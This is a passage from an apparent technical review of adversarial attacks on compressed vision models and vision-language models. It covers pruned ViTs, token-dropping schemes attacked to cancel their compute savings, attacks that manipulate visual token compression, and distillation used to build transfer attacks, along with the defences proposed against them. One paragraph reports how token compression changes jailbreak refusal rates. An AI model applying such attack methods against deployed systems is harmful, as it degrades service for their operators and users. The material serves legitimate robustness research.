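With a common form of the neuron penalty, which also shrinks the weights overall, robustness rose slightly when the penalty was weak and fell as it grew stronger. A similar balance of opposing effects might explain why the studies that Pavlitska and colleagues reviewed disagree.

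For transformers, only experiments support the argument. The proof treats each layer as a fixed matrix followed by ReLU, but self-attention computes its averaging weights from the tokens. An attacker can therefore change both the values being averaged and their weights. The layer's sensitivity also depends on the size of the tokens, not just on the matrices. LayerNorm limits the size of the tokens that enter attention, so a comparable bound may exist, but Barsbey and colleagues do not derive one.

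### Pruning for robustness, and the gap for transformers

Some engineers choose which weights to delete by their effect on robustness, an approach known as adversarial pruning. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the aim as

$$M^* = \underset{\|M\|_0 \le k}{\arg\min} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(f(x_i + \delta_i;\, M \odot \theta),\, y_i\right),$$

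where $\|M\|_0$ is the number of weights kept. The inner maximum finds the worst perturbation for each image, and the outer minimum looks for the mask that copes best with all of them. Solving this exactly is impractical because the number of possible masks is enormous, so each method approximates it. HYDRA, for example, learns an importance score for every weight under attack and deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

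In a survey of more than 50 papers, Piras and colleagues found 26 methods for pruning models while keeping them robust to attack. Of these, 21 can delete individual weights and 13 can delete whole structures. They warn that the published results probably overstate robustness. Only nine methods had been tested against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is usually stronger than PGD alone, and three had been tested against PGD with fewer than ten steps. Almost all the papers also reported robustness at a single perturbation budget, which doesn't show how quickly robustness falls as attacks get stronger. They therefore re-tested the available methods under the same conditions, mainly on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. According to Barsbey and colleagues, systematic benchmarks of this kind show that such methods are only marginally better than pruning based on the weights themselves.

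Results from two of the methods support the explanation based on sensitive directions. Barsbey and colleagues measured the matrix norms that govern $\ell_\infty$ attacks in networks pruned with HARP or grouped kernel pruning. Both methods kept these norms lower than simpler pruning did, although neither is designed to. Grouped kernel pruning uses no adversarial training, so adversarial training cannot fully explain the lower norms.

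*S2AP* (2025) describes its experiment on ViTs as the first to use adversarial pruning on that architecture. It modifies how existing methods choose their pruning masks. The ViT experiment used HYDRA because HARP's way of setting a separate pruning rate for each layer does not directly suit transformers. Robustness improved by up to two percentage points across the CNNs and transformers tested. This result compares one form of adversarial pruning with another, so it does not show whether a pruned ViT is easier to fool than its full model.

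Few papers seem to test attacks on ViTs pruned in the ordinary way. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) removed 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 12 heads in each block of a ViT-B/16. ImageNet accuracy fell as more heads were removed, but fine-tuning restored it to nearly the full model's level. One rule for choosing heads best preserved accuracy, while another best preserved the model's ability to recognise unfamiliar kinds of image. Neither measure involves an attacker, but the difference is a reason not to choose heads by clean accuracy alone.

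An experimenter could test the adversarial robustness of the same pruned models by attacking them directly and with adversarial examples made on the full ViT, at several perturbation budgets from about 2/255 upwards. An unpruned ViT with the same fine-tuning would serve as a control. Removing a head cannot raise the largest singular value of any weight matrix, but it could still make the whole block more sensitive, even before fine-tuning, because the heads may partly cancel the disturbances in each other's outputs.

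## Dropping image tokens at run time

Weight pruning removes the same weights for every image, whereas token pruning keeps every weight and drops different tokens depending on the image. An attacker can therefore influence the model's computation as well as its output. An altered image may make the model discard the patches it needs or, in some schemes, keep so many tokens that pruning saves no computation.

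### How DynamicViT chooses tokens

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *DynamicViT*, added small scoring modules to existing ViTs. In a model with 12 blocks, the modules sit before the 4th, 7th and 10th. Each one works as follows:

1. A small network shortens every token to half its length, which gives a local description of each patch.

2. A second network does the same, and the module averages its outputs over all tokens still in use. The result is one description of the whole image.

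3. The module joins the two descriptions, and a third network turns them into a probability of keeping the token and a probability of dropping it.

4. A mask of ones and zeros records the decisions. Each stage multiplies the old mask by the new one, so a dropped token never returns. The class token always stays.

Training the modules is difficult because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, the same problem that rounding causes in quantised networks. Rao and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax, a way of drawing random decisions that still lets gradients through. A second problem is that images processed together would keep different numbers of tokens, which prevents parallel computation. Setting the dropped tokens to zero does not solve this, because the softmax turns a score of zero into a positive weight. Rao and colleagues instead keep every token during training but block the dropped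 ones from attention:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(P_{ij})\,G_{ij}}{\sum_k \exp(P_{ik})\,G_{ik}}.$$

$P_{ij}$ measures how well token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key. $G_{ij}$ is 1 if the model keeps token $j$ or if $i = j$, and 0 otherwise, so a dropped token contributes nothing to the other tokens.

The training loss combines the classification error, how much the final tokens and class probabilities differ from the original model's, and how far the share of tokens kept is from a target. Training lasts 30 passes through the data. The ViT's own weights stay fixed for the first five passes and then change slowly, so they end up close to their original values but not identical.

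At run time, the model ranks the tokens by their probability of being worth keeping and retains the top $\lfloor \rho^s N \rfloor$ at stage $s$, where $\rho$ is the keep rate. With 196 tokens and a keep rate of 0.7, the count falls to 137, then 96, then 67. Three blocks run at each of these four counts, so the blocks process 63% as many tokens as in the full model. This is consistent with the measured saving for DeiT-S, which needed 2.9 billion operations per image instead of 4.6 billion. It processed 54% more images a second, and its accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 79.3%.

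Rao and colleagues also compared other ways of choosing tokens that use the same amount of computation. Dropping random tokens gave 77.5% accuracy, and dropping tokens from the same positions in every image gave 73.4%. ImageNet classification evidently tolerates a fairly poor choice of tokens, so an attacker who only scrambled the ranking might gain little. To do serious damage through the choice of tokens alone, the attacker would probably have to make the model drop the tokens that show the object.

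### What happens to an attack made on the full model

A perturbation computed on the full model normally covers all 196 patches. At a keep rate of 0.7, DynamicViT drops 59 of them after three blocks, another 41 after six and another 29 after nine. The perturbation in a dropped patch can still affect the prediction, because attention spreads it to other tokens, including the class token, before the model removes the patch. It can also change the scores that determine which tokens the model keeps.

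An extreme case shows how much dropping tokens could weaken an attack. Suppose the full model's gradient is equally strong in all 196 patches, and the pruned model has the same gradient in the 67 patches that remain after pruning but is unaffected by the others. To first order, the attack then raises the pruned model's loss by 67/196, or 34%, of the increase in the full model's loss.

The norm determines whether changes to dropped patches waste any of the attacker's budget. An $\ell_2$ budget is a single total for the whole image, so changes to dropped patches leave less for the others. An attacker with access to the pruned model would concentrate on the 67 remaining patches, and the transferred attack achieves only $\sqrt{67/196}$, or 58%, of that attacker's gain. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each pixel has its own limit, so changing a dropped patch leaves no less for the others. The transferred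 attack is then as strong as one made with access to the pruned model, although both are weaker than an attack on the full model.

The real loss should be smaller, because dropped patches still influence the early blocks and the patches kept probably carry more of the gradient. Parekh and colleagues found that attacks from the full DeiT transferred less well as the pruned model dropped more tokens. This fits the account above, but fine-tuning the weights could have the same effect. Running the pruned model with its scoring modules switched off would separate the two explanations, because the weights stay the same and any change in the attack's success comes from dropping tokens.

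### Attacks that cancel the savings

DynamicViT keeps the same number of tokens for every image, so an attacker cannot increase the computation it uses. Other schemes vary the number so that easy images need less computation. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on three of these schemes.

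The first, A-ViT, gives token $j$ a halting score in every block $l$:

$$h_j^l = \sigma(\gamma Z_{j,0}^l + \beta).$$

$Z_{j,0}^l$ is a single entry of the token's vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ scale and shift it, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model stops processing a token once its scores add up to a threshold just below 1. If the threshold is 0.99, the model stops processing a token that scores 0.25 in each block after four blocks. A token that scores 0.08 in each block reaches only 0.96 after all 12 blocks, so the model processes it in every block.

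Adaptive token sampling (ATS) ranks tokens by

$$S_j = \frac{A_{1,j}\,\|V_j\|}{\sum_i A_{1,i}\,\|V_i\|},$$

where $A_{1,j}$ is the class token's attention to token $j$ and $V_j$ is that token's value vector. ATS draws tokens in proportion to $S_j$ and keeps each one it has drawn at least once. If a few tokens dominate, it draws them repeatedly and keeps few in total. If all tokens score equally, it keeps nearly all of them. The third scheme, AdaViT, uses small decision networks to switch off tokens, attention heads and whole blocks.

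All these signals depend smoothly on the pixels, so an attacker can alter an image so that the model keeps more tokens. The DeSparsify attack computes a faint perturbation for each image and tries to preserve the model's answer so that the output doesn't reveal the attack. The SlowFormer attack trains one visible patch to work on any image. The table shows the number of operations per image, in billions, for small ViTs, which need 4.60 billion without pruning.

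| Scheme | No attack | SlowFormer | DeSparsify | Share of savings that DeSparsify cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.70 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 100% |
| ATS | 3.10 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 73% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 43% |

A-ViT loses the largest share of its savings, as the last column shows, but it saved the least to begin with, and its operation count rises by only 24%. AdaViT keeps more than half of its savings, yet its operation count rises by 45%. An engineer who has chosen a battery for the normal workload needs to know the increase in operations. Goyal and colleagues also report that DeSparsify raised energy use by about 72% and memory use by 37%, but they don't attribute these figures to a particular scheme. Operation counts may therefore understate the harm.

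DeSparsify is harder to notice than SlowFormer because it lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while SlowFormer lowered it by more than 76 points.

According to the survey, an image made to defeat one pruning scheme often transfers poorly to another. This is probably because the schemes rely on different signals. Ordinary attacks can exploit what image classifiers share, since they all have to recognise the same objects, but two pruning schemes need not rank tokens alike. Most of these attacks also require knowledge of the scheme. They have little or no effect on compression that fixes the computation in advance, such as weight pruning.

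One defence caps the number of tokens in each block at the average for ordinary images. If an altered image exceeds the cap, the model drops the excess tokens at random or by a confidence rule. With the confidence rule, computation under the DeSparsify attack fell to 3.17 billion operations for ATS and 2.36 billion for AdaViT, both close to normal, but only to 3.95 billion for A-ViT. The survey reports that the attack still cancels 36.9% of A-ViT's savings in computation, but the operation counts in its tables imply about 28%.

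Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, clean the image before it reaches the model and leave the model unchanged. Their defence resizes the image by a random factor of up to 10%, replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and applies JPEG compression. They tested it on 500 ImageNet images against DeSparsify, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ATS as the only pruning scheme. The table gives the results for DeiT-Small.

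| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Billion operations | Savings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.5 | 3.12 | 31.4 |
| Attack | 65.1 | 3.98 | 12.4 |
| Attack, with MOAT | 73.7 | 3.26 | 28.2 |
| No attack, with MOAT | 76.5 | 3.16 | 30.5 |

MOAT restores most of the savings and adds almost no computation. Its abstract gives the remaining loss as at most 3.4%, which matches the loss measured in percentage points of savings. With MOAT, DeiT-Small still performs 4.5% more operations under attack than it does without an attack.

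MOAT's larger drawback is that it lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 7 points, and by 11.6 points for DeiT-Tiny, whereas ATS alone did not lower accuracy in this test. A gentler setting kept DeiT-Small's clean accuracy at 79.1%, but the attack then cancelled 12.1% of the savings, up from 7.5%.

Goyal and colleagues also test MOAT only against attackers who do not know about the defence. They argue that random resizing and JPEG rounding make gradients unreliable, but they do not test an attack designed to handle both. Attackers can often approximate such steps, as they can with the rounding in quantised networks, so the robustness may partly be gradient masking. Fixing the number of tokens, as DynamicViT does, removes the weakness, but the model then uses as much computation on easy images as on hard ones.

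### Compressed visual tokens in vision-language models

In 2026, several groups studied attacks on token compression in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A vision encoder, usually a ViT, turns the image into tokens, and a language model processes them together with the question. LLaVA, the model in many of these tests, produces 576 visual tokens, and a compressor might keep 16 to 192 of them. Many compressors act after the encoder finishes, so a patch they discard could already have influenced the others in every block of the ViT.

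In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack is less effective when it targets tokens that the compressor will discard. They restricted VEAttack, which distorts the encoder's tokens, to the tokens with the highest attention. The table shows LLaVA's percentage accuracy under attack.

| Tokens attacked | Model keeps 192 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps 16 |
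|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 55.7 | 53.5 | 49.7 |
| Top 192 | 50.7 | 48.8 | 45.3 |
| Top 64 | 53.2 | 48.7 | 44.7 |
| Top 16 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 44.4 |

Matching the attack to the model lowers accuracy by about another five points, so the waste is modest. Aiming at too few tokens can be worse than aiming at all of them, so an attacker who does not know how many tokens the model keeps faces a trade-off. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' attack, CAGE, weights each token by its chance of being kept across a range of plausible settings. It is also designed to raise the ranking of the most distorted tokens. CAGE lowered accuracy more than VEAttack did across five compressors.

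In the first row, the attack on all tokens leaves the model less accurate the fewer tokens it keeps, which conflicts with Parekh and colleagues' result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain this by showing that VEAttack most distorts the high-attention tokens, which the compressor keeps. However, a model with fewer tokens probably also makes more mistakes without an attack, which could explain part of the trend.

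Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, instead attribute the damage to the choice of tokens. They added random noise to images, then forced the compressor to use the token ranking from the clean image. Performance recovered almost to its level without noise, so most of the damage came from keeping the wrong tokens rather than from changes to the tokens themselves. The noise was random, so a deliberate attack could still distort the tokens more.

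In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every attacked image through the same model with and without compression, to separate the weaknesses compression introduces from those the model already had. They count a failure as specific to compression only if both versions answered correctly before the attack and the uncompressed one still does afterwards. The table gives percentages at a budget of 4/255. The last column averages over three datasets, four compressors and four token counts. CAA is the attack from *Less Is More*. CIRA, Li and colleagues' own attack, changes the ranking of tokens but tries to preserve the content of those it displaces.

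| Attack | Uncompressed model fails | Only the compressed model fails |
|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 45.95 | 5.49 |
| CAGE | 50.20 | 5.92 |
| CAA | 3.32 | 3.24 |
| CIRA | 6.92 | 20.35 |

VEAttack mostly exploits weaknesses that the uncompressed model already has, as the inheritance view predicts. But CIRA exploits a weakness that compression adds. Its success rate rises from 12.0% when the model keeps 192 tokens to 28.8% when it keeps 32, and a firm that tests only the uncompressed model would miss these failures. An attack with a low figure in the last column can still be harmful. CAGE already fools the uncompressed model on half of the questions, and none of those can count as specific to compression.

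It remains uncertain how much more vulnerable compression makes these models. *Less Is More* reports an average score of 47.61% for CAA on its own measure of the extra harm from compression, far above the 3.24% in the table. The measures differ, and CAA is tailored to a particular compression setting, whereas Li and colleagues reused each image across all the compressors. That reuse cannot fully explain the gap, because CAA's rate was also about 3% on FastV, which drops tokens at the layer that Li and colleagues' version of CAA targets.

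Li and colleagues also found evidence that the choice of tokens causes many of these failures. In cases where VEAttack had fooled only the compressed model, they swapped 7.5% of the individually retained tokens for discarded ones. Swaps guided by the correct answer fixed 42.0% of the failures, compared with 17.4% for random swaps. The discarded tokens often still held the information the model needed.

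CIRA requires the vision encoder's weights, which are often public, but not the language model or the compressor, so keeping the compressor secret is weak protection. Li and colleagues' defence ranks the tokens in four slightly shifted copies of the image and keeps those that rank highly on average. With VisionZip, one of the four compressors, it reduced CIRA's success from 18.2% to 3.4%. An attack that took the shifts into account reached 12.7% with the defence and 17.0% without it.

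Dropping tokens can also make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, a different threat in which an attacker tries to make the model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) dropped the visual tokens that matched the text least well, and the average refusal rate of Qwen-2.5-VL, a vision-language model, rose from 20.4% to 33.7%. Dropping the best-matched tokens instead made the model less safe. Four existing compressors left the average between 19.8% and 22.7%, but some results on individual test sets changed much more. On one of the three sets, FastV reduced refusals from 19% to zero.

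## What a distilled model inherits from its teacher

Quantised and pruned models keep weights from the full model. A distilled student usually has its own weights and learns about its teacher only from the teacher's outputs or internal features. An attack made on the teacher may still fool the student. Separately, a teacher that resists attacks may or may not pass on its robustness. In tests on CNNs, students were easier to fool with their teacher's adversarial examples than networks trained without a teacher. Students often did not inherit robustness unless the training method aimed to preserve it.

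### What the student learns to match

A classifier gives each class $j$ a score $z_j$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_j(z;\tau) = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}.$$

For three classes with scores of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities at $\tau = 1$ are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At $\tau = 4$ they are 57%, 27% and 16%, which shows the student more clearly how the teacher ranks the wrong classes. In the form used by Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, the loss is

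$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(z_s, y) - \alpha\,\tau^2 \sum_j p_j(z_t;\tau)\,\log p_j(z_s;\tau),$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the student's and teacher's scores. The first term rewards the correct label $y$, and the second pulls the student's softened probabilities towards the teacher's. The weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ balance the two. Dividing the scores by $\tau$ shrinks the gradient, and the factor $\tau^2$ makes up for that.

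Other methods match what happens inside the network. Feature matching, which Ojha and colleagues call Hint, adds the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f_t - r(f_s)\right\|^2,$$

where $f_t$ and $f_s$ are features from a chosen layer of each network and $r$ is a learned mapping that makes their sizes agree. Contrastive distillation pulls the two networks' features together if they come from the same image and pushes them apart if the images belong to different classes. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, also describe attention transfer, in which the student learns to reproduce maps of where the teacher's features respond most strongly in the image. MiniViT's loss on queries, keys and values applies a similar idea to transformers.

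DeiT takes a different route. Its distilled version adds a second extra token, the distillation token, next to the class token. Both pass through every block and exchange information with the patches through attention, but each has its own classifier. The class token's classifier learns from the true label and the distillation token's from the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(z_{class}, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(z_{distil}, \hat{y}_t).$$

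Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the teacher's top-ranked class, so the loss has no temperature and the student is not trained on the teacher's other probabilities. At test time, the model combines the two classifiers' outputs. Touvron and colleagues found that a CNN made a better teacher than a transformer. Their default teacher, RegNetY-16GF, classified 82.9% of ImageNet images correctly.

### Attacks made on the teacher

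Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher, a distilled student and an independent student of the same design. They altered 5,000 ImageNet test images with five steps of I-FGSM and kept those that changed the teacher's prediction, about 85% of them. They measured how often these images fooled each student. The table gives the percentages, averaged over two students in each case.

| Attacked model → student | Independent student | Output matching | Feature matching | Contrastive |
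|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (teacher) → ResNet-18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| VGG-19 (teacher) → VGG-11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| VGG-19 (teacher) → ResNet-18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| ViT-B/32 (teacher) → ResNet-18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| ResNet-18 (not the teacher) → VGG-11 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

With a CNN teacher, distillation raised the rate by 4 to 18 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the rise ranged from 7 to 31 points. The largest was for ShuffleNet, a small CNN, whose rate went from 31.2% to 62.6% with feature matching.

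The last row tests whether distillation made the students easier to fool in general. Ojha and colleagues attacked the same VGG-11 students with examples made on a ResNet-18 that had taught none of them. The distilled students' fooling rates were less than two points above the independent model's, compared with 7 to 18 points for attacks made on their teacher. Most of the added weakness is therefore specific to attacks made on the teacher. Differences in accuracy don't explain it. When Ojha and colleagues picked distilled ResNet-18s that were no more accurate than the independent one, attacks made on the teacher still fooled the distilled models more often.

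Architecture mattered more than the teacher in one comparison. Examples made on VGG-19 fooled a VGG-11 that was not distilled from it 62.3% of the time, but fooled the ResNet-18s that were distilled from it at most 49.0% of the time. A distilled student also matches its teacher much less closely than a quantised model matches its original. Yang and colleagues' attacks on a full CNN almost always fooled its 8-bit version, whereas the ResNet-50 examples in the distillation experiment fooled the distilled ResNet-18s about half the time. The two experiments used different attack settings, so the comparison is rough.

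Ojha and colleagues explain the inheritance with a linear classifier. Many different boundaries can put every training image on the correct side, and a student that learns only from labels can settle on any of them. If the student must also reproduce the teacher's score $w_t^\top x_i + b_t$ for every image, each image adds an equation that its weights and bias must satisfy. With $m$ input features, $m+1$ suitably independent images leave only the teacher's own weights and bias as a solution, so the student has the same boundary and the same adversarial examples as the teacher.

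Distillation makes the student match its teacher only partially, because deep networks can behave nonlinearly between training images. In a test on handwritten digits, Ojha and colleagues compared how the student and teacher divided planes through random triples of images. Output matching raised the overlap only from 0.91 to 0.93 on the kind of image used for distillation. The overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.67 on digits with coloured backgrounds, which the teacher had trained on but the student had never seen.

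A ResNet-18 distilled from the ViT teacher inherited almost none of the teacher's weaknesses. With output matching, the loss gave the teacher's outputs the same weight as in the VGG-19 to VGG-11 case, so a weaker teaching signal does not explain the result. Ojha and colleagues found that distillation made a ResNet-18's internal features more like those of a ResNet-50 teacher, but with a Swin teacher the similarity barely increased except at the output. They suggest that the two designs are too different for current distillation methods to overcome. They did not attack any transformer students.

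### Whether DeiT's teacher leaves it open to attacks made on CNNs

DeiT reverses that last case by using a CNN to teach a transformer. Touvron and colleagues found that the distilled DeiT's decisions were closer to its CNN teacher's than to those of a DeiT trained on labels alone. This similarity might make the distilled DeiT easier to fool with attacks computed on CNNs, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested this directly. Naseer and colleagues' results do not answer the question, because the DeiT models they used as sources were all trained without a CNN teacher.

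The indirect evidence suggests a small effect at most. Ojha and colleagues attribute inheritance to the teacher's probabilities, which reflect how far each image lies from the decision boundary, but DeiT's loss passes on only the top class. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) found that some kinds of robustness depend on the student's architecture. A DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 performed much better than its teacher on unusual images, while a ResNet-50 taught by a DeiT-S did worse than its teacher by 7.0 points on a set of difficult natural photographs and 6.2 points on images with added noise, blur and similar damage. None of these images were adversarial, however.

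A direct test would need no new training, because both versions of DeiT-B are public. An experimenter could attack the RegNetY teacher and compare how often the resulting adversarial examples fool each version. Attacking a second CNN that taught neither version would provide the same kind of control that Ojha and colleagues used.

### Training a student in order to attack the teacher

An attacker can also use distillation to make a source model. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) distils public CNNs into a student whose adversarial examples transfer well to a hidden target. In *Model Mimic Attack*, Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024) make the hidden target itself the teacher and attack one chosen image as follows:

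1. Send the teacher a few images, including the one to attack, and record the probabilities it returns.
2. Train a student until it reproduces those answers.
3. Attack the student with PGD and send the results to the teacher.
4. If none of them fools the teacher, add them to the training set with the teacher's answers and return to step 2.

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this loop eventually succeeds. Every new student must match the teacher's probabilities on all its training images to within $\varepsilon/4$. Near the attacked image, the difference between the two models must never change faster than some rate $\beta$. PGD must also find an adversarial example for every student within a distance $\delta$ of that image.

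All the student's adversarial examples then lie in a bounded region, so a new one must eventually fall within $\varepsilon/4\beta$ of an earlier one. The student already matches the teacher to within $\varepsilon/4$ at the earlier point, and the gap between the two models can grow by at most another $\varepsilon/4$ over that distance. If the student's wrong class leads the runner-up by more than $\varepsilon$ at the new example, the teacher must give the same wrong answer.

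The guarantee has little bearing on real systems. It requires the teacher's full probabilities, and Lukyanov and colleagues note that it does not cover a service that returns only a label. Strictly speaking, it also excludes quantised teachers, because their outputs jump from one level to the next and no finite $\beta$ limits a jump. And if the teacher has no adversarial example within $\delta$, the conclusion is false and at least one assumption must fail, so the theorem can't show that a particular teacher is vulnerable.

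The proof rules out an endless search, but the search could still take a very long time. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values. If two examples count as close only when they lie within $\delta/2$ of each other, the region has room for at least $2^{3072}$ examples, no two of which are close. That number has more than 900 digits, and the proof does not rule out a search of that length.

With a small CNN as the student, the attack needed an average of 33 queries to find its first adversarial example for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The Square Attack needed 368, although the methods compared did not all have the same budget. These averages count only successful attacks, and the teacher was weak, classifying only 82% of clean images correctly.

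The repeated distillation on which the proof depends seems to have contributed little to the attack's success. The share of further attempts that fooled the teacher was 66% after the first round and 68% after the tenth. Ordinary transfer at a generous budget of 0.05, about 13/255, probably contributed more. A ResNet-18 student, which could imitate the teacher better, needed 530 queries. Lukyanov and colleagues used only ResNets as teachers, so the query counts may not apply to ViTs.

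### Robust teachers with fragile students

The second question matters only if the teacher has some robustness to pass on. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues distilled several CNNs into MobileNetV2, a small CNN for phones, using clean CIFAR-10 images without the true labels. The table shows percentage accuracy without an attack and under 20-step PGD. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

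| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.5 | 44.5 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.4 | 45.8 | 92.5 | 5.5 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.9 | 56.6 | 85.6 | 21.7 |

The same method preserved most of one teacher's robustness but almost none of another's. The student in the third row was eight points more accurate on clean images than its teacher, which hints at the reason. Large networks often fit their training images almost perfectly. If this teacher did, its outputs on those images were close to the true labels and contained little information about its decision boundary. The student would then have learned much the same thing as from labels alone.

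Goldblum and colleagues found that a student's robustness dropped quickly as they gave the true labels more weight in training. On CIFAR-100, giving the labels 5% of the weight raised a student's clean accuracy from 25.5% to 75.9% but lowered its robust accuracy from 1.3% to 0.02%.

A student that exactly matches its teacher's outputs on every training image can still be fragile. Suppose both networks give the same outputs on one of these images, with the correct class leading by 1. If an attacker can reduce the teacher's lead by 0.1 for each unit of perturbation, the teacher's answer changes after 10 units. If the student's lead falls by 5 per unit, its answer changes after 0.2 units. The distillation loss is still zero because it compares the outputs only at the image itself. Ojha and colleagues' linear example does not extend to this case, since a linear student's outputs cannot change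 faster than its teacher's between training images.

Goldblum and colleagues' remedy, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), trains the student on attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\left(S_\theta(x+\delta),\, T(x)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(S_\theta(x), y).$$

The perturbation $\delta$ comes from a PGD attack on the current student $S_\theta$, and KL measures the difference between the student's and teacher's softened probabilities. Training pushes the student to give the same output on the attacked image as the teacher $T$ gives on the clean one. With the adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, ARD gave MobileNetV2 a robust accuracy of 50.2%, higher than the teacher's 44.5%. A student cannot inherit more robustness than its teacher has, so part of the gain must come from training on attacked images.

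A later comparison by Zou and colleagues suggests that the teacher adds little to adversarial training. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack. Accuracy was 46.6% with ordinary adversarial training, 45.8% with ARD and 47.8% with their own method, DARD, which also uses the teacher's outputs on attacked images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 20.9%, 21.5% and 23.4%.

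### Matching the teacher's gradients

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, tackled the steepness problem without computing any adversarial examples. Their method, KDIGA, adds a third term to the distillation loss:

$$\lambda\left\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f^s(x), y) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f^t(x), y)\right\|_2.$$

The student $f^s$ now has to match both the teacher's answer on each image and the way the teacher's loss responds to small changes in the image. Shao, Yi and colleagues prove that a student with a training loss of exactly zero is at least as robust as its teacher if both networks are linear around each image, but a softmax classifier can't reach zero loss. As a classifier becomes certain of the true label, the gradient of its loss shrinks towards zero, so the gradient-matching term constrains the student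 less.

Their second result needs no such assumption. For any perturbation $\delta$ within a budget $\epsilon$,

$$\left|\mathcal{L}^s(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}^t(x+\delta)\right| \le c_s + c_t + \mathcal{L}^s(x) + \mathcal{L}^t(x) + \epsilon\,\|g_s - g_t\|.$$

The two models' losses are $\mathcal{L}^s$ and $\mathcal{L}^t$, and their gradients at $x$ are $g_s$ and $g_t$. The terms $c_s$ and $c_t$ measure how far each loss departs from linear within the budget. Matching the gradients reduces only the last term. Shao, Yi and colleagues measured two of these quantities on CIFAR-10 for MobileNetV2 students of a TRADES-trained WideResNet with 56.7% robust accuracy. They used a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

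| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gradient mismatch | Student's departure from linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 92.6 | 6.0 | 1.96 | 10.3 |
| KDIGA | 93.0 | 17.8 | 0.59 | 4.9 |
| ARD | 91.7 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 3.0 |
| KDIGA and ARD together | 90.7 | 27.5 | 0.38 | 2.4 |

KDIGA matches the teacher's gradients about as well as ARD does, but its loss surface is more curved and its robust accuracy is lower. The accuracy gap is far larger at 1/255, where KDIGA students scored 60.7% and ARD students 80.4%. However, KDIGA needs less computation. ARD did not converge in Shao, Yi and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, so they used only KDIGA there.

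In one of those experiments, Shao, Yi and colleagues used KDIGA to fine-tune a transformer student, a pretrained ViT-S/16, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the teacher. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy under attack measured on 1,000 images.

| Model | No attack | PGD, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | PGD, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher | 63.1 | 59.4 | 42.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
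| ViT-S before KDIGA | 77.6 | 24.6 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-S after KDIGA | 77.7 | 50.4 | 32.6 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, plain distillation | 66.3 | 1.5 | – | 0.0 | – |
| ResNet-18, KDIGA | 54.2 | 37.5 | 31.9 | 9.2 | 3.9 |

The ViT became much more robust at a perturbation budget of 0.003 and kept its clean accuracy, whereas KDIGA lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by twelve points compared with plain distillation. At 0.01 (about 2.5/255), AutoAttack reduced the ViT's accuracy to almost zero. The teacher still had 30% accuracy at that budget, so the student copied its behaviour only very close to each image. The table lacks a ViT fine-tuned with plain distillation, so it doesn't show how much of the ViT's gain comes from the gradient term.

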